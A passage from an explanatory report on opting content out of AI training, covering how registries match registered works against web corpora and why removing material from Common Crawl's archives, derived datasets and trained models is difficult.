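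However, wanting to appear in AI search is a reason to admit search crawlers, and most large developers let sites do that while refusing training. Of the 18 start-ups that blocked a training crawler, 15 blocked no AI search crawlers, and Shoptet's default makes the same distinction. A wish for visibility explains why owners say nothing about training only if they don't know they can separate search from training, or don't trust developers to keep them separate. That distrust would be reasonable with Google, whose training opt-out also covers grounding in Gemini. We also can't infer a wish for visibility from the 467 start-up sites (82% of the total) whose files name no AI crawler. Mehri and colleagues run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, and they caution that their results don't extend to publishers or the web at large.

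Ignorance and lack of means therefore seem the best explanation for artists, while visibility may matter a good deal to shops and start-ups. Nobody has yet asked the owners of silent sites directly. Lawenda suggests interviewing owners on hosted platforms to find out whether they know the setting exists. This would be cheap, and we would learn more from it than from another crawl.

### What a default records

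A refusal set by default can protect people who would have wanted it but would never have found the setting. It records the platform's decision, and whether the owner agrees with it is a guess. The courts haven't settled whether such a refusal counts in law.

Defaults can also make a site appear to invite AI use when its owner never chose to. Some sites publish llms.txt, a file intended to help AI models use their content. Web Almanac found traces of one plugin, All in One SEO, in 39.6% of these files, and concluded that having the file isn't always a deliberate choice. A developer who dismisses default refusals as meaningless should be just as reluctant to treat a default llms.txt file as permission.

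A consent registry would face the same problem on a larger scale. If it accepted entries from platforms, Shoptet could register all its shops in an afternoon without asking the shopkeepers, and coverage would jump. That might be worth allowing, but the registry should record who set each preference and whether the owner confirmed it, so that developers, courts and researchers can tell owners' choices from platforms' choices. It should also let owners overrule the platform, since some shopkeepers would rather be in the training data.

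Platforms can ask people instead of setting a default. Since July 2025 Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers, and a platform that required an answer would no longer have to interpret silence. Lawenda sees this as the design that best ties a refusal to an informed choice, while a default reaches the most sites. The question would still need careful design, because field studies of cookie notices have found that preselected options and even a notice's position on the page change how people respond. Two platforms could therefore ask similar customers the same question and record very different answers.

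## Matching registry entries against billions of pages

After someone registers a work, dataset builders still have to find it in their corpora. They may remove material that nobody registered (a false match) or leave registered material in (a missed match). Looking up a domain produces few errors of either kind, but recognising altered photographs among billions of others produces both. Loosening the matching criteria to miss fewer copies also produces more false matches.

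### Names and exact copies

If an entry names a website or a repository, the builder can use a join, a database operation that links rows from two tables when they share a value. One table lists the corpus's pages with their domains, and the other lists the registered domains. The August 2026 web archive drew on 33.1 million domains, so one lookup per domain is enough to check more than two billion pages against the registry.

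Most errors come from changed names. If a programmer opts out and later renames the account, a search for the old name may find nothing in the next snapshot. In The Stack v3, Hugging Face also records each repository's numeric GitHub ID, which stays the same after a rename, so a list of opted-out IDs would be more reliable than a list of names.

A join can't find copies at other addresses. The simplest way to find those is to compute a hash from the whole file, as California's DROP does from email addresses. Different files practically never have the same hash by accident. In the full corpus of The Stack v3, Hugging Face stores identical files only once, under their SHA-1 hash, with a list of every repository that contains them. Anyone can therefore look up a file that its author has withdrawn and find all the verbatim copies in one step.

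But changing a single byte, such as a digit of the year in a copyright notice, gives a completely different hash. When the sailing forum's software deleted the harbour picture's metadata, the file's hash changed, even though every pixel may have stayed the same. Web pages are harder to match, because their dates, advertisements and visitor counts change between visits. Archives also cut off long files. Common Crawl truncates them at 5 mebibytes (1 mebibyte before March 2025), so its copy of a long report may have a different hash from the publisher's original.

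### Near-duplicate text

To find texts that are nearly the same, a builder could measure the Jaccard similarity of every pair, but the 15.6 billion files with content in The Stack v3 would make about 10²⁰ pairs. Hugging Face instead used MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing (LSH), which picks out the likely pairs without examining the rest. It works like this:

1. The builder uses a hash function to give each of a file's five-token runs an effectively random number, and keeps only the smallest.
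2. If you pool the runs of two files, each distinct run is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two files have the same minimum only if that run occurs in both, so the probability that their minimums agree equals their Jaccard similarity.
3. One agreement could be luck, so the builder repeats this with 256 different hash functions. Each file now has a signature of 256 numbers. Two files with a similarity of 0.7 will agree on about 179 of them, give or take 7 or so.
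4. The builder cuts each signature into bands, for example 32 bands of eight numbers, and puts files into the same bucket if all eight numbers in a band agree. Files that never share a bucket are not compared.
5. The builder then checks the remaining pairs, discards those with a similarity below 0.7, and groups the others into clusters.

With 32 bands of eight, two files with similarity J share at least one bucket with probability 1 − (1 − J⁸)³². This rises steeply as files become more alike:

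| Jaccard similarity | Chance of sharing a bucket |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.7 | 85% |
| 0.9 | Over 99.99% |

A registry could use the same method by storing a signature for each text. At four bytes per number, the signatures of 6.5 million texts would take up only 6.7 gigabytes, and a developer could put them in the same buckets as the corpus.

However, this method finds documents that are similar as a whole, while much of what people copy ends up inside something else. If someone quotes 200 words of a registered 1,000-word essay on a 2,000-word page, the similarity is only 7%, counting each word as one token. Even if a forum member posts the entire essay, another 1,000 words of menus and comments on the page would reduce the similarity to 50%, well below the usual threshold. The builder could instead measure containment, the share of the essay's runs that appear on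 the page, which would be 100% for the full copy and about 20% for the quotation. But standard MinHash buckets don't search for containment, so the builder would have to divide pages into passages and index many more items. The builder would also have to decide how much quotation is too much, since people are often entitled to quote.

Small edits also lower the similarity quickly. Changing every twentieth word alters a quarter of the five-word runs, which reduces the similarity to 0.6. A translation shares almost no runs with the original, and a thorough paraphrase by a language model shares few. Comparing meanings instead of words could catch some translations and paraphrases, but it would also flag two reporters' independent accounts of the same football match.

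### Pictures and sound

Image fingerprints encode what a picture looks like. One simple kind shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records a 1 wherever a square is brighter than its right-hand neighbour and a 0 wherever it isn't, which gives 64 bits. The Hamming distance between two fingerprints is the number of positions at which their bits differ, and the developer treats two pictures as copies if that distance is below some threshold.

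Resizing or recompressing the harbour picture barely changes this pattern, and removing the metadata doesn't change it at all. Wikimedia's *CommonsDB* project page describes a demonstration in which a tool used the ISCC to find the high-definition copy of an uploaded low-resolution photo. Cropping can change the pattern more, because it moves everything in the picture to different squares. Cropping a thin strip from the edge might change a few bits, while removing the left half of the harbour would leave little of the original code. Pasting the picture into a collage has a similar effect.

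Neural networks can learn to ignore more of these changes. Facebook's researchers tested this in a 2021 contest, in which entrants had to find altered copies of images in a collection where most had no counterpart. *Results and Findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (Papakipos et al.) reports that every submission scored lower on pictures of faces than on generic images. This is a bad sign for the nurse, whose portrait resembles thousands of others taken against a plain background.

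Audio fingerprints apply the same idea to short stretches of a recording. *Enhancing Neural Audio Fingerprint Robustness to Audio Degradation for Music Identification* tested them against background noise, room acoustics and the effects of different microphones. Those conditions matter for an app that recognises songs in a noisy bar, but audio files collected from the web are often cleaner, so matching them should be easier. A fingerprint of one recording won't reliably find a cover version, though, even though the songwriter has rights in both. The songwriter would need a registry entry for each recording, including covers by other people.

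### What the ISCC adds

The ISCC, the Commission study's chosen fingerprint, combines several of these methods. Wolters Kluwer describes five layers:

| Layer | Computed from | What a match suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-code | Title and other descriptive metadata, if available | The descriptions are similar |
| Semantic-code | The content's meaning | The subject is similar, perhaps in a different work |
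| Content-code | The text, image or sound itself | One is a copy, perhaps resized or converted |
| Data-code | The file's raw bytes | The files are largely the same |
| Instance-code | The exact file | The files are identical |

The copy of the harbour picture without metadata would not match on the instance-code but should still match on the content-code. Anyone can compute the content-code from the file, so no office is needed to assign numbers. Common Crawl sees this as a way to join Europe's separate rights databases without first deciding who controls the numbering.

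Sources disagree about whether the code identifies a work or a file. According to the Commission study, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, it provides "work-level identification regardless of where or how a work is shared". But the standard, ISO's *Information and documentation — International Standard Content Code (ISCC)* (2024), assigns each code to a specific digital asset, meaning a file. Keller and colleagues, who built CommonsDB on the ISCC, also write that the codes can signal that two files are similar but "cannot automatically determine" that they contain the same work. The file-level description seems more accurate, because a novel and its translation are closely related in copyright law, but only the semantic layer has any chance of connecting them.

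According to Keller and colleagues, modified content has a different fingerprint, which will probably still match "up to a certain level of modification". The developer has to choose that level. Wolters Kluwer also goes too far when it says that copying and reformatting cannot alter a fingerprint.

In the Commission study's design, a developer has to obtain a work before computing its ISCC and checking the registry. This order is a little awkward, because the developer learns that the owner has reserved the right to copy the work for mining only after copying it. Site-level entries avoid this because developers check them before crawling.

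Rightsholders and developers must also compute the code from roughly the same content. This is fairly easy with a photograph, which is a self-contained file. But a writer might compute the code from the manuscript of an article, while the developer computes it from a web page that also has menus, advertisements and comments. Unless their software separates the article from the rest of the page in the same way, the codes may not match even if the page contains every word of the article.

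Wolters Kluwer compares the developer's check to a sieve that filters out refused items, but concedes that a yes-or-no answer grossly oversimplifies the result. At a minimum, the developer would want to know which layers matched and how closely, because an identical file deserves a different response from a picture of a similar subject.

### Do the codes collide?

Bitkom calls the ISCC's image and text matching outdated and "collision-prone", meaning different works too often get the same or similar codes. It argues that even modest error rates would cause huge numbers of false and missed matches across the web. It also complains that nobody has properly defined how similar two codes must be to count as a match. Bitkom gives no error rates, but some of its argument can be checked with arithmetic.

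Common Crawl's September 2026 archive has 2.17 billion pages. Compare them with a registry of 6.5 million refusals, about the size of CommonsDB, and for simplicity give each page and each entry a single 64-bit code. That makes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ pairs. If the codes were random, we would expect this many matches by pure chance:

| Bits allowed to differ | Possible codes within that distance | Expected chance matches |
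| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0008 |
| 3 | 43,745 | 33 |
| 8 | 5.1 billion | 3.9 million |

(The chance that a random pair matches is the number in the middle column divided by 2⁶⁴, the number of possible codes. Multiplying by the number of pairs gives the last column.)

A developer who allows three bits to differ could quickly review all 33 chance matches. If the developer allows eight, about one page in 550 would match an unrelated entry. Bitkom's complaint about thresholds is serious because two developers could both claim to check the registry and get very different results.

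Longer codes would solve the problem of chance matches. If codes had 128 bits and 16 were allowed to differ, the same proportion as eight in 64, the expected number of chance matches would fall from 3.9 million to about 0.005.

Real codes aren't random, though, so there will be more false matches than the table suggests. A sailing forum, for example, has many photographs with a bright sky above a dark sea, and a code based on brightness will put them close together. Web pages made from the same template have a similar problem. Longer codes can help only to the extent that they capture details in which the pictures differ.

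*Identification of MIR-flickr near-duplicate images* (Cardillo, 2015) searched one million photographs and found 1,958 clusters of near-duplicates, probably almost all there were. A million images make 500 billion pairs, so a method that wrongly matched only one pair in a million would produce 500,000 false pairs, far more than the real ones. Connor and Cardillo conclude that as collections grow, avoiding false matches becomes more important than speed or the ability to find every copy, and that even very fast and sensitive methods are "completely useless" without it.

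In later tests on Cardillo's collection, the best neural network found 96% of near-duplicates, with about 1.4 false matches per million comparisons. At that rate, comparing 2.17 billion pages with 6.5 million entries would produce about 20 billion false matches, or nine per page. A developer would have to set a much stricter threshold and accept missing more altered copies.

Most testing of the ISCC itself comes from its developers. Sebastian Posth ran the ISCC Foundation (2020) tests, and his company now supplies software for CommonsDB. ISCC's *TwinSpect* is an open benchmark that makes altered versions of public media files and measures how well the codes retrieve them, so it is a good way to find out how many altered copies the ISCC misses.

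It is much harder to show that false matches are rare enough. Even if a test on a million images produced no false matches, the usual statistical rule for events that haven't been observed means the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 6 in a trillion pairs. That would allow about 85,000 false matches in the example. A convincing test would therefore have to run on something close to a real web corpus, with people checking a sample of the matches.

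McCarthy argues that CommonsDB has already shown that such registries work reliably "at production scale", and points to instant lookups on ordinary hardware. This addresses the worry that queries would be slow, but not the worry about collisions, because faster lookups don't make matches more accurate. Most of the difficulty also comes from the billions of items a developer would compare with the registry, rather than from the 6.5 million records in it.

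### Why most removals could be wrong

Even a low error rate per page can make a large share of removals wrong if few pages are registered. Suppose one page in 1,000 is registered, and the developer finds 90% of those but also flags one in 1,000 of the other pages by mistake. About 53% of the pages removed would then be unregistered.

| | Pages | Flagged for removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered | 2.17 million | 1.95 million |
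| Not registered | 2,168 million | 2.17 million |

About 47% of the removals would be correct. Finding every registered page would raise this to just 50%. Reducing false matches to one page in 100,000 would raise it to 99%, so the developer should work on false matches first.

The number of false matches grows in proportion to the number of registry entries, because each new entry is one more thing that an unrelated page can resemble. Spawning counted 80 million opted-out works in 2023. With that many entries, the 3.9 million chance matches at eight bits would become 48 million. A threshold that works in a pilot may therefore need tightening as more people register, and the tighter threshold would miss some altered copies that the pilot would have caught.

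The harm from a false match depends on whether the registry records refusals or permissions. If it records refusals, the developer in the example wrongly excludes 2.17 million pages, or 0.1% of the archive, and would hardly notice. The people who wanted those pages in the corpus would lose out, probably without being told. If the registry records permissions, as CommonsDB does, a false match leads a developer to treat someone's protected photograph as free to use. It would make sense to accept fairly loose matches for refusals and require nearly exact ones for permissions.

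The operator can prevent some of the worst errors by refusing entries with too little content. A registered photo of a plain white wall might match millions of images, and the text "Page not found" might match millions of pages. Hugging Face excludes files with fewer than five tokens from its duplicate search, but a registry would need a much higher minimum.

A second check would help more. In the MinHash procedure, the builder uses buckets to find candidates and then discards pairs that are too different. A developer could similarly use the ISCC to find possible matches and a slower, more accurate program to compare the actual pictures. But a registry that stores only codes has no pictures to compare. CommonsDB declarations include a web address for the work, so the developer could fetch the original from there. If the owner keeps the work offline, false matches would be harder to rule out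 unless the owner supplied a copy or a more detailed fingerprint.

### What the search costs

Bitkom also objects that similarity matching across the open web needs significant computing power from both rightsholders and developers. Comparing the codes, at least, takes little computing power. If a processor core compares a billion pairs a second, it would need 163 days for all 1.4 × 10¹⁶ pairs, and 1,000 cores would need about four hours.

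An index reduces the computing time further. To find codes that differ by at most three bits, a developer can split each 64-bit code into four blocks of 16. Three differing bits can fall in at most three blocks, so matching codes must share at least one identical block. The developer looks up each block and compares only the entries that share it, which is about 400 per page instead of 6.5 million. One core could finish the job in roughly 15 minutes. Allowing eight bits to differ requires nine shorter blocks and raises the number of comparisons per page to over 400,000. Loose matching therefore takes longer as well as being less accurate, though one core could still do it in 11 days. Software projects already build such indexes. AboutCode's *Data Structure Design for efficient index search* describes one for recognising snippets of source code within a chosen Hamming distance.

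Most of the work is reading billions of items and computing a code for each, which developers who remove near-duplicates already do. If a registry used the same MinHash signatures, checking 6.5 million entries would be like adding 0.3% more documents to a duplicate search over 2.17 billion pages. But developers split text differently and choose their own hash functions, so their signatures aren't compatible with each other or with the ISCC. They would have to compute the ISCC separately, ideally while the file is already open for another step. The extra computation isn't negligible, especially for video, but it is small compared with training a large model on the same data.

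Bitkom considers it "technically brittle" to standardise on any single fingerprinting method, because the methods keep improving. A registry that stores only today's fingerprints can't compute better ones later without asking every owner for the file again. But if each developer used a different method, rightsholders would have to supply a fingerprint for every one of them. A registry could reduce the risk of relying on one method by accepting several kinds of fingerprint for the same work and adding new kinds over time.

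Developers should also keep the codes they compute, so that they can compare new refusals with the stored codes without rereading the whole corpus.

### Copies across the web and in forks

A content-based search is only worthwhile if copies are common. Many of the copies in web archives are repeat captures of the same address. *Common Crawl* (Nagel, 2023) reports that the archive held 240 billion captures of 70 billion distinct addresses by early 2023, an average of 3.4 per address. A registry of addresses would cover all of these repeat captures. Cardillo's 1,958 clusters show that near-duplicates also exist under separate entries, but they come from a single photo collection. They don't show how often people repost a picture on other sites, where a content-based entry would be most useful.

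Code is easier to study because The Stack v3 records copies. GitHub users often fork a repository, making their own version to modify, and they also paste files from one project into another. For each fork, Hugging Face records the original repository. For each file, it lists all the repositories with an identical copy and identifies the file's cluster of near-duplicates. A builder could use these fields to trace most copies of a programmer's code. But the opt-out still works by repository and owner, so an owner's request would not remove copies in forks and other projects from the full corpus.

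The training edition keeps one file per cluster, so the effect of an opt-out can depend on whether the builder removes opted-out repositories before or after removing duplicates. Suppose the file that the builder kept came from the programmer's own repository. If the builder removes that repository first, a copy from a fork can take the file's place, and the code stays in the training data under someone else's name. If the builder removes duplicates first, the forks' copies are already gone, so the opt-out removes the code. But if the builder had kept a copy from a more popular project, the programmer's opt-out removes nothing from the training edition in either order.

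Deleting a whole cluster whenever one of its repositories opts out would remove too much. Many projects contain unmodified copies of popular libraries, so a programmer who withdrew a small hobby project could unintentionally delete a widely used library from the entire corpus. Clusters can also include files that have little in common. If the first version of a file resembles the second, and the second resembles the third, all three end up together even if the first and third are very different.

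A more careful rule would remove exact copies of files that appeared first in the withdrawn repository. It would also cover forks, but these may contain other people's work, so it would be fairer to delete only the files that came from the original. The builder could exempt outside libraries and automatically generated files, which Hugging Face flags in the metadata, and leave looser matches for someone to review. The rule's main weakness is its reliance on dates. Hugging Face cautions that file timestamps are only as accurate as GitHub's metadata, and a programmer may have written the code years before uploading it. A copy could then appear older than the original, and the programmer would have to prove authorship.

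## Removing material from archives, copies and trained models

When a developer finds registered material in their own dataset, deleting it is easy. Removal gets difficult because other people also have copies, and the registry's operator usually controls few of them. Suppose the newspaper published its profile of the nurse in 2018, and in December 2026 it decides to withdraw its whole site from AI training. By then the profile could be in all of these places:

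| Where the profile is | Who can act | What they can do | What they can't reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The live site | The newspaper | Delete the page or block crawlers | Anything that crawlers saved earlier |
| Common Crawl's archive | Common Crawl | Skip the site in new crawls, hide it in search tools, or rewrite old files | Files that people have downloaded |
| Datasets made from the archive | Each dataset's maintainers | Delete the page and publish a new version | Old versions on users' machines |
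| Re-uploads and private copies | Whoever holds or hosts them | Delete the files | Copies nobody knows about |
| Trained models | The developer | Retrain, try to make the model forget, filter its answers, or withdraw it | Models that people have downloaded |

The newspaper directly controls only its own site. It can block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, in robots.txt or have its server refuse the crawler's requests. Other bots can pose as CCBot, so Common Crawl explains how to recognise the real one. The site owner looks up the hostname for the visitor's IP address, checks that it belongs to Common Crawl, and confirms that the hostname resolves to the same address.

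Taking a site offline wouldn't remove archived copies of its pages, and could make them harder to exclude from training. A developer can clean an old corpus by fetching each site's current robots.txt and applying it to pages saved years ago, but this doesn't work if the site no longer exists. An opt-out recorded in a registry would still work in that case.

### Common Crawl's registry

Common Crawl (2025) opened its opt-out registry on 17 September 2025 by publishing every legal request it had received, because many users of its data didn't know about the requests. A developer who downloads a 2018 crawl can use the list to discard pages from the listed domains before training. Common Crawl doesn't have to change the archive, but the developer has to know about the list and choose to use it.

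By April 2026, Common Crawl had marked the announcement as obsolete without explaining why, but the registry continued. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reported in June that the list had an entry from the News/Media Alliance, an American publishers' association, covering more than 900 news sites. That same month, Common Crawl's director, Skrenta (2026), wrote in *Common Crawl Foundation* that the organization was continuing to "refine and develop" the registry.

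The association had asked for many of those additions in a letter dated 29 April, published as News/Media Alliance's *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026). In *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026), Bloomberg counted 20 publishers in the group, including CNN, NBC and USA Today. The letter also criticised the registry because its link was one of 27 at the bottom of Common Crawl's home page, and because the accompanying text said that these publishers had asked to be left out of crawls, but not that users should leave their pages out of training.

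The publishers want an explicit warning, terms of use that prohibit AI training, and contact details so that developers can ask for a licence. Skrenta seems unlikely to enforce such terms. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* reports that when The Atlantic asked him about a milder condition, requiring users to credit Common Crawl, he replied, "We can't police that whole thing." Common Crawl couldn't catch every violation, but a condition would still matter to large companies because their lawyers read the terms.

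Registry operators also have to clean up the entries they receive, as the list of sites attached to the publishers' letter shows. It names mycentraljersey.com three times, gives a single page address for the Outdoor Channel, and includes the Boston Globe's mobile apps, which aren't domains. Software that took the Outdoor Channel entry literally would protect one page and miss the rest of the site. Another entry covers fandom.com "and all of its subdomains". Fandom hosts wikis written by volunteers, so the company has refused on behalf of many people who may not have been asked.

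### Rewriting an old archive

A crawl archive consists of thousands of large files in the WARC format, each with pages from many sites stored one after another. An index records which file a page is in, where it starts and how long it is. If Common Crawl cut the profile out of the middle of a file, every later page in that file would move, and the index would give the wrong positions for them. Common Crawl would also have to publish new checksums, the codes users check to confirm that a file is unaltered.

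Common Crawl said in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), its reply to The Atlantic, that its file format is immutable and that it can't edit published files "without breaking their integrity". When asked to remove material, it instead leaves the addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools and indices. This makes a single article harder to find but does little to stop AI training, because a developer who downloads the whole archive can read every page without the index.

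Common Crawl chose to make its archive immutable and could change that. It could replace the file with one that omits the profile, or overwrite the profile with filler of the same length so that the other pages keep their positions in the file. The publishers point out in their letter that Common Crawl's terms reserve the right to remove any crawled content at any time.

Removing material from Common Crawl's archive would be a large job, but a feasible one. Common Crawl describes the archive as "many petabytes". If it takes up 10 petabytes and one processor core can read and rewrite 100 megabytes a second, a thousand cores would get through it in about 28 hours. Staff would also need to rebuild the indexes, check the results and find room for the new files before deleting the old ones, which is a lot for a small team. But a single pass could apply every request received so far, so Common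 Crawl could do it once a year, with nearly the same effort for 1,000 publishers as for one. It could start with the files of extracted text, which take up about a fourteenth of the space.

Removing material can also make research harder to reproduce. A linguist who published a result from the 2018 crawl may want others to check it on exactly the same data. Common Crawl could keep the original files for approved researchers and give everyone else the cleaned version, though that would make the archive less open than its founders intended. It would also have to remove the material everywhere it publishes the data. In 2026 it began experimenting with a second channel by putting its April crawl on Hugging Face as well as on Amazon's servers.

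### Did Common Crawl remove what it said it had?

Publishers have been asking Common Crawl to delete their articles since at least 2023, and they particularly object to the archiving of paywalled articles. According to an investigation by Alex Reisner in The Atlantic, described by PPC Land, many news sites send the full text to every visitor and then run code that hides it from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, saves the text without running the code. Common Crawl says it does not go behind paywalls, log in to sites or try to evade restrictions.

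The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its content in July 2023, and that November a Times spokesperson was pleased that it had complied. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents Danish publishers, made its request in July 2024. That December, Common Crawl's attorney wrote that about 50% of the Danish content "has been removed". Another publisher heard that removal was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete.

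Reisner reported on 4 November 2025 that he had found large numbers of articles from the Times and the Danish publishers still in the archive. The storage system records when each file was last modified, and none of the content files appeared to have changed since 2016. The public search tool returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained Times articles. Searches for more than 1,000 other domains produced similar results, and at least one publisher had concluded from the tool that its articles were gone.

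Common Crawl replied the same day that it had never lied to publishers. It said it had answered every request, made the changes that were technically possible, and never claimed that removal was "instantaneous or complete". It added that the search tool was built for efficient searching, not for confirming removals.

The reply doesn't explain the percentages, and Skrenta didn't answer when Reisner asked where they came from. If nobody can delete pages from the files, it is unclear what the attorney meant by 50% of the content. Perhaps it was the share of addresses that Common Crawl had hidden from its indices. The search results are easier to explain, because hidden addresses would produce exactly this message. Common Crawl could have avoided the confusion by displaying "withheld at the owner's request" instead.

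It is also unclear whether Common Crawl deleted the articles in the Dutch case. BREIN, an anti-piracy organisation, asked it to remove more than two million articles on behalf of Dutch news publishers, and announced the result on the day Reisner's article appeared. Creative Industries News' *Common Crawl removes over two million news articles from its database* reported that Common Crawl "has removed" them. Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands* reported both that Common Crawl was removing them and that it had complied. But that same day, Common Crawl said it couldn't edit its files. Unless it made an exception for the Dutch publishers, it probably hid the addresses and stopped crawling them, and developers could still get the articles by downloading the old files.

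The News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, wrote in its April 2026 letter that some members had sent removal requests more than two and a half years earlier "to no avail". In June, Tobitt reported on a cease and desist letter in which Digital Content Next, an American trade body for online publishers, demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected content and delete what it had. The group had heard that Common Crawl sometimes confirmed it was complying, then said much later that the cost of solving technical problems prevented it. The group's lawyers are considering whether these statements were fraudulent or negligent misrepresentations. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter.

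The publishers have much stronger evidence than Common Crawl on whether the articles were still in the archives. Common Crawl's own account of its method implies that the old files still contain them. This doesn't establish that it meant to mislead anyone, since a small organisation that loosely used "remove" to mean "hide" could have written the same emails. Cost is a more believable obstacle to deleting the articles than the file format. The News/Media Alliance calculates that over 60% of the money donated to Common Crawl in 2024 came from donors linked to AI companies or data brokers, so it would be reasonable to ask those donors to pay for the deletion.

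The two sides also disagree about who should have to act. According to Search Engine Journal's *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*, Digital Content Next thinks Common Crawl should need permission before including publishers' content, while Skrenta supports standards that let sites state their preferences. Even a perfect removal process would meet only part of Digital Content Next's demand.

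### Datasets made from the archive

Even if Common Crawl rewrote every file tomorrow, the profile would still be in datasets that other people had already built. Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* reports that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and October 2023 were trained on Common Crawl data. Many developers get it through filtered versions such as C4, FineWeb and DCLM, and Reisner counted more than 50 others. In September 2024, Rights Alliance's *Common Crawl web archive stops illegal copying of Danish media houses' content* announced that Common Crawl had stopped copying Danish media sites, but this couldn't remove Danish articles from datasets already built from older crawls.

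C4 and FineWeb store each page's URL with its text, so their maintainers could delete the newspaper's pages by domain in one step. If a dataset's builder has discarded the URLs, someone would have to search for the text itself. The newspaper's harder job is to find all these datasets and write to each maintainer. It would be far better if maintainers checked Common Crawl's registry before every release, because one request would reach all of them.

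Open datasets mostly handle removal requests one at a time. FineWeb's maintainers at Hugging Face automatically replace email addresses and public IP addresses, and offer a form for people who find other personal information about themselves. The Allen Institute for AI has a similar form for Dolma. Because these forms are for personal data, they suit individuals better than publishers who want to withdraw a whole publication.

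In December 2023, LAION took its LAION-5B image dataset offline after Stanford researchers reported that it linked to suspected child sexual abuse material. It compared the dataset with lists from child protection organisations, and in August 2024 released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, without 2,236 suspect links. LAION also invited people with older copies to compare them with the new release and delete whatever was missing from it. This is a good way to pass on removals, since people who already have the images don't have to download them again, and LAION doesn't have to publish a separate list of the illegal links. But the process took eight months, even though the material was illegal to possess and specialists had already catalogued it, and a newspaper's request would be much less urgent.

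### Re-uploads and private copies

Anyone who downloads an open dataset can usually upload it again, perhaps under another name. The Stack v3's licence allows this. If someone re-uploads v3.0 and a programmer later opts out, the next official release will omit the programmer's code, but the re-uploaded copy will still contain it. The copy's page may also still carry the original promise that maintainers remove opted-out repositories before each patch release, even though the uploader never made that promise.

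The company hosting the files has the most power to remove copies. Hugging Face could search for copies of a withdrawn dataset by comparing file hashes, and ask the uploaders to update or delete them. This check would miss copies with reordered rows or different compression, so it would mostly catch uploaders who weren't trying to hide anything, who are probably the majority.

Copyright groups have forced some datasets offline. BREIN got an unnamed person to remove a Dutch-language dataset under a cease and desist order, and the Danish Rights Alliance had earlier forced the removal of Books3, a huge collection of books (Sterling, 2024, *Copyright group takes down Dutch language AI dataset*). The Dutch dataset drew on tens of thousands of books, news sites and subtitles. BREIN's director conceded that it was hard to tell whether AI companies had already used it, according to Digital Watch's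 *Dutch copyright group shuts down AI training dataset*. A takedown stops new downloads from one place but requires nothing of people who already have the files.

Some copies were never public, because developers keep their own crawls and other companies may sell theirs. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that the New York Times and several regional newspapers have accused Brave, a browser and search company, of selling scraped articles to leading AI companies. If that is true, a publisher's articles would still circulate through Brave even if Common Crawl deleted all of them.

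### Models that have already trained on it

The surest way to remove the profile from a model is to train the model again without it. Retraining the largest StarCoder2 model, which has 15 billion parameters and trained on 4.3 trillion tokens, would cost roughly $540,000. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 3.9 × 10²³ in total. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 270,000 hours, at an assumed $2 an hour. Frontier models need hundreds of times as much computing or more. No developer will spend that on one newspaper, although a single retraining could cover every request received since the last one.

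Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the same result by adjusting the finished model. Training makes a model better at predicting a text, so the simplest method reverses the process, adjusting the parameters until the model gets worse at predicting the profile. The developer also keeps training it on other material so that it can still write English. Ideally, the adjusted model would behave exactly like one that had never been trained on the profile.

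Removing material from a trained model usually doesn't work well in practice. For *MUSE*, a benchmark presented in 2025, Shi, Lee and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods by trying to make language models forget Harry Potter books or news articles. Most methods reduced the models' ability to recite the text, but they often damaged general performance too. They also worked poorly for large removals and for requests that arrived one after another, as requests from a registry would.

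Compression can also bring back forgotten material. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, also presented in 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities. The models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. That figure rose to 83% after the researchers compressed the models by rounding each parameter to four bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. These methods change each parameter only slightly, so rounding can undo many of the changes. If the newspaper tested only the uncompressed model, it could conclude that unlearning had worked while users were running a compressed version that retained far more.

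Output filters check a model's responses without changing the model. GitHub offers one for Copilot that blocks suggestions matching public code over roughly 150 characters. A developer could similarly block long passages from the profile, or refuse questions about where the nurse works. Filters are inexpensive and take effect immediately, but they don't address a newspaper's objection to the training itself. They also often miss paraphrases, and people who download a model can run it without the filter.

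Developers can plan for removal requests. *FlexOlmo*, a 2025 project led by the Allen Institute for AI, lets data owners train separate modules on their own data and add them to a shared model. If an owner later withdraws, the developer switches off that owner's module without retraining the rest. This could work well for a few dozen publishers with large archives, but building a module for each of the millions of people whose pages are in a web crawl would be impractical. Switching off a module also doesn't remove copies of the same data that went into the shared part of the model.

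Developers can also withdraw the whole model. In January 2025 BREIN got GEITje-7B, a Dutch language model, taken offline because its training data included tens of thousands of books from the pirate library LibGen, Piracy Monitor reported. Within two weeks a second developer withdrew a model, "without further discussion" according to BREIN. That is understandable for an individual facing a copyright organisation, but a company with millions of paying customers would resist more. Withdrawing a model would also be a disproportionate response to one newspaper's late opt-out.

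### Why registries promise only future exclusion

Registry operators mostly promise to keep material out of future crawls, datasets or models. They can do this by filtering a list before the next release, whereas deleting every existing copy would require thousands of strangers to cooperate. Developers also have reason to prefer future exclusion, because they have to assemble a corpus for the next model anyway and leaving material out then takes almost no extra work.

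How soon a late opt-out takes effect depends on how often developers train new models on a new corpus. Suppose a developer finalizes its training corpus once a year, releases the model six months later, and keeps it in service for two years. If the newspaper opts out the day after the corpus closes, the first model without the profile will appear 18 months later, and the developer won't retire the last model trained on the profile until 30 months after the request. For a request that arrives at a random time, the average wait for a model without the material is 12 months.

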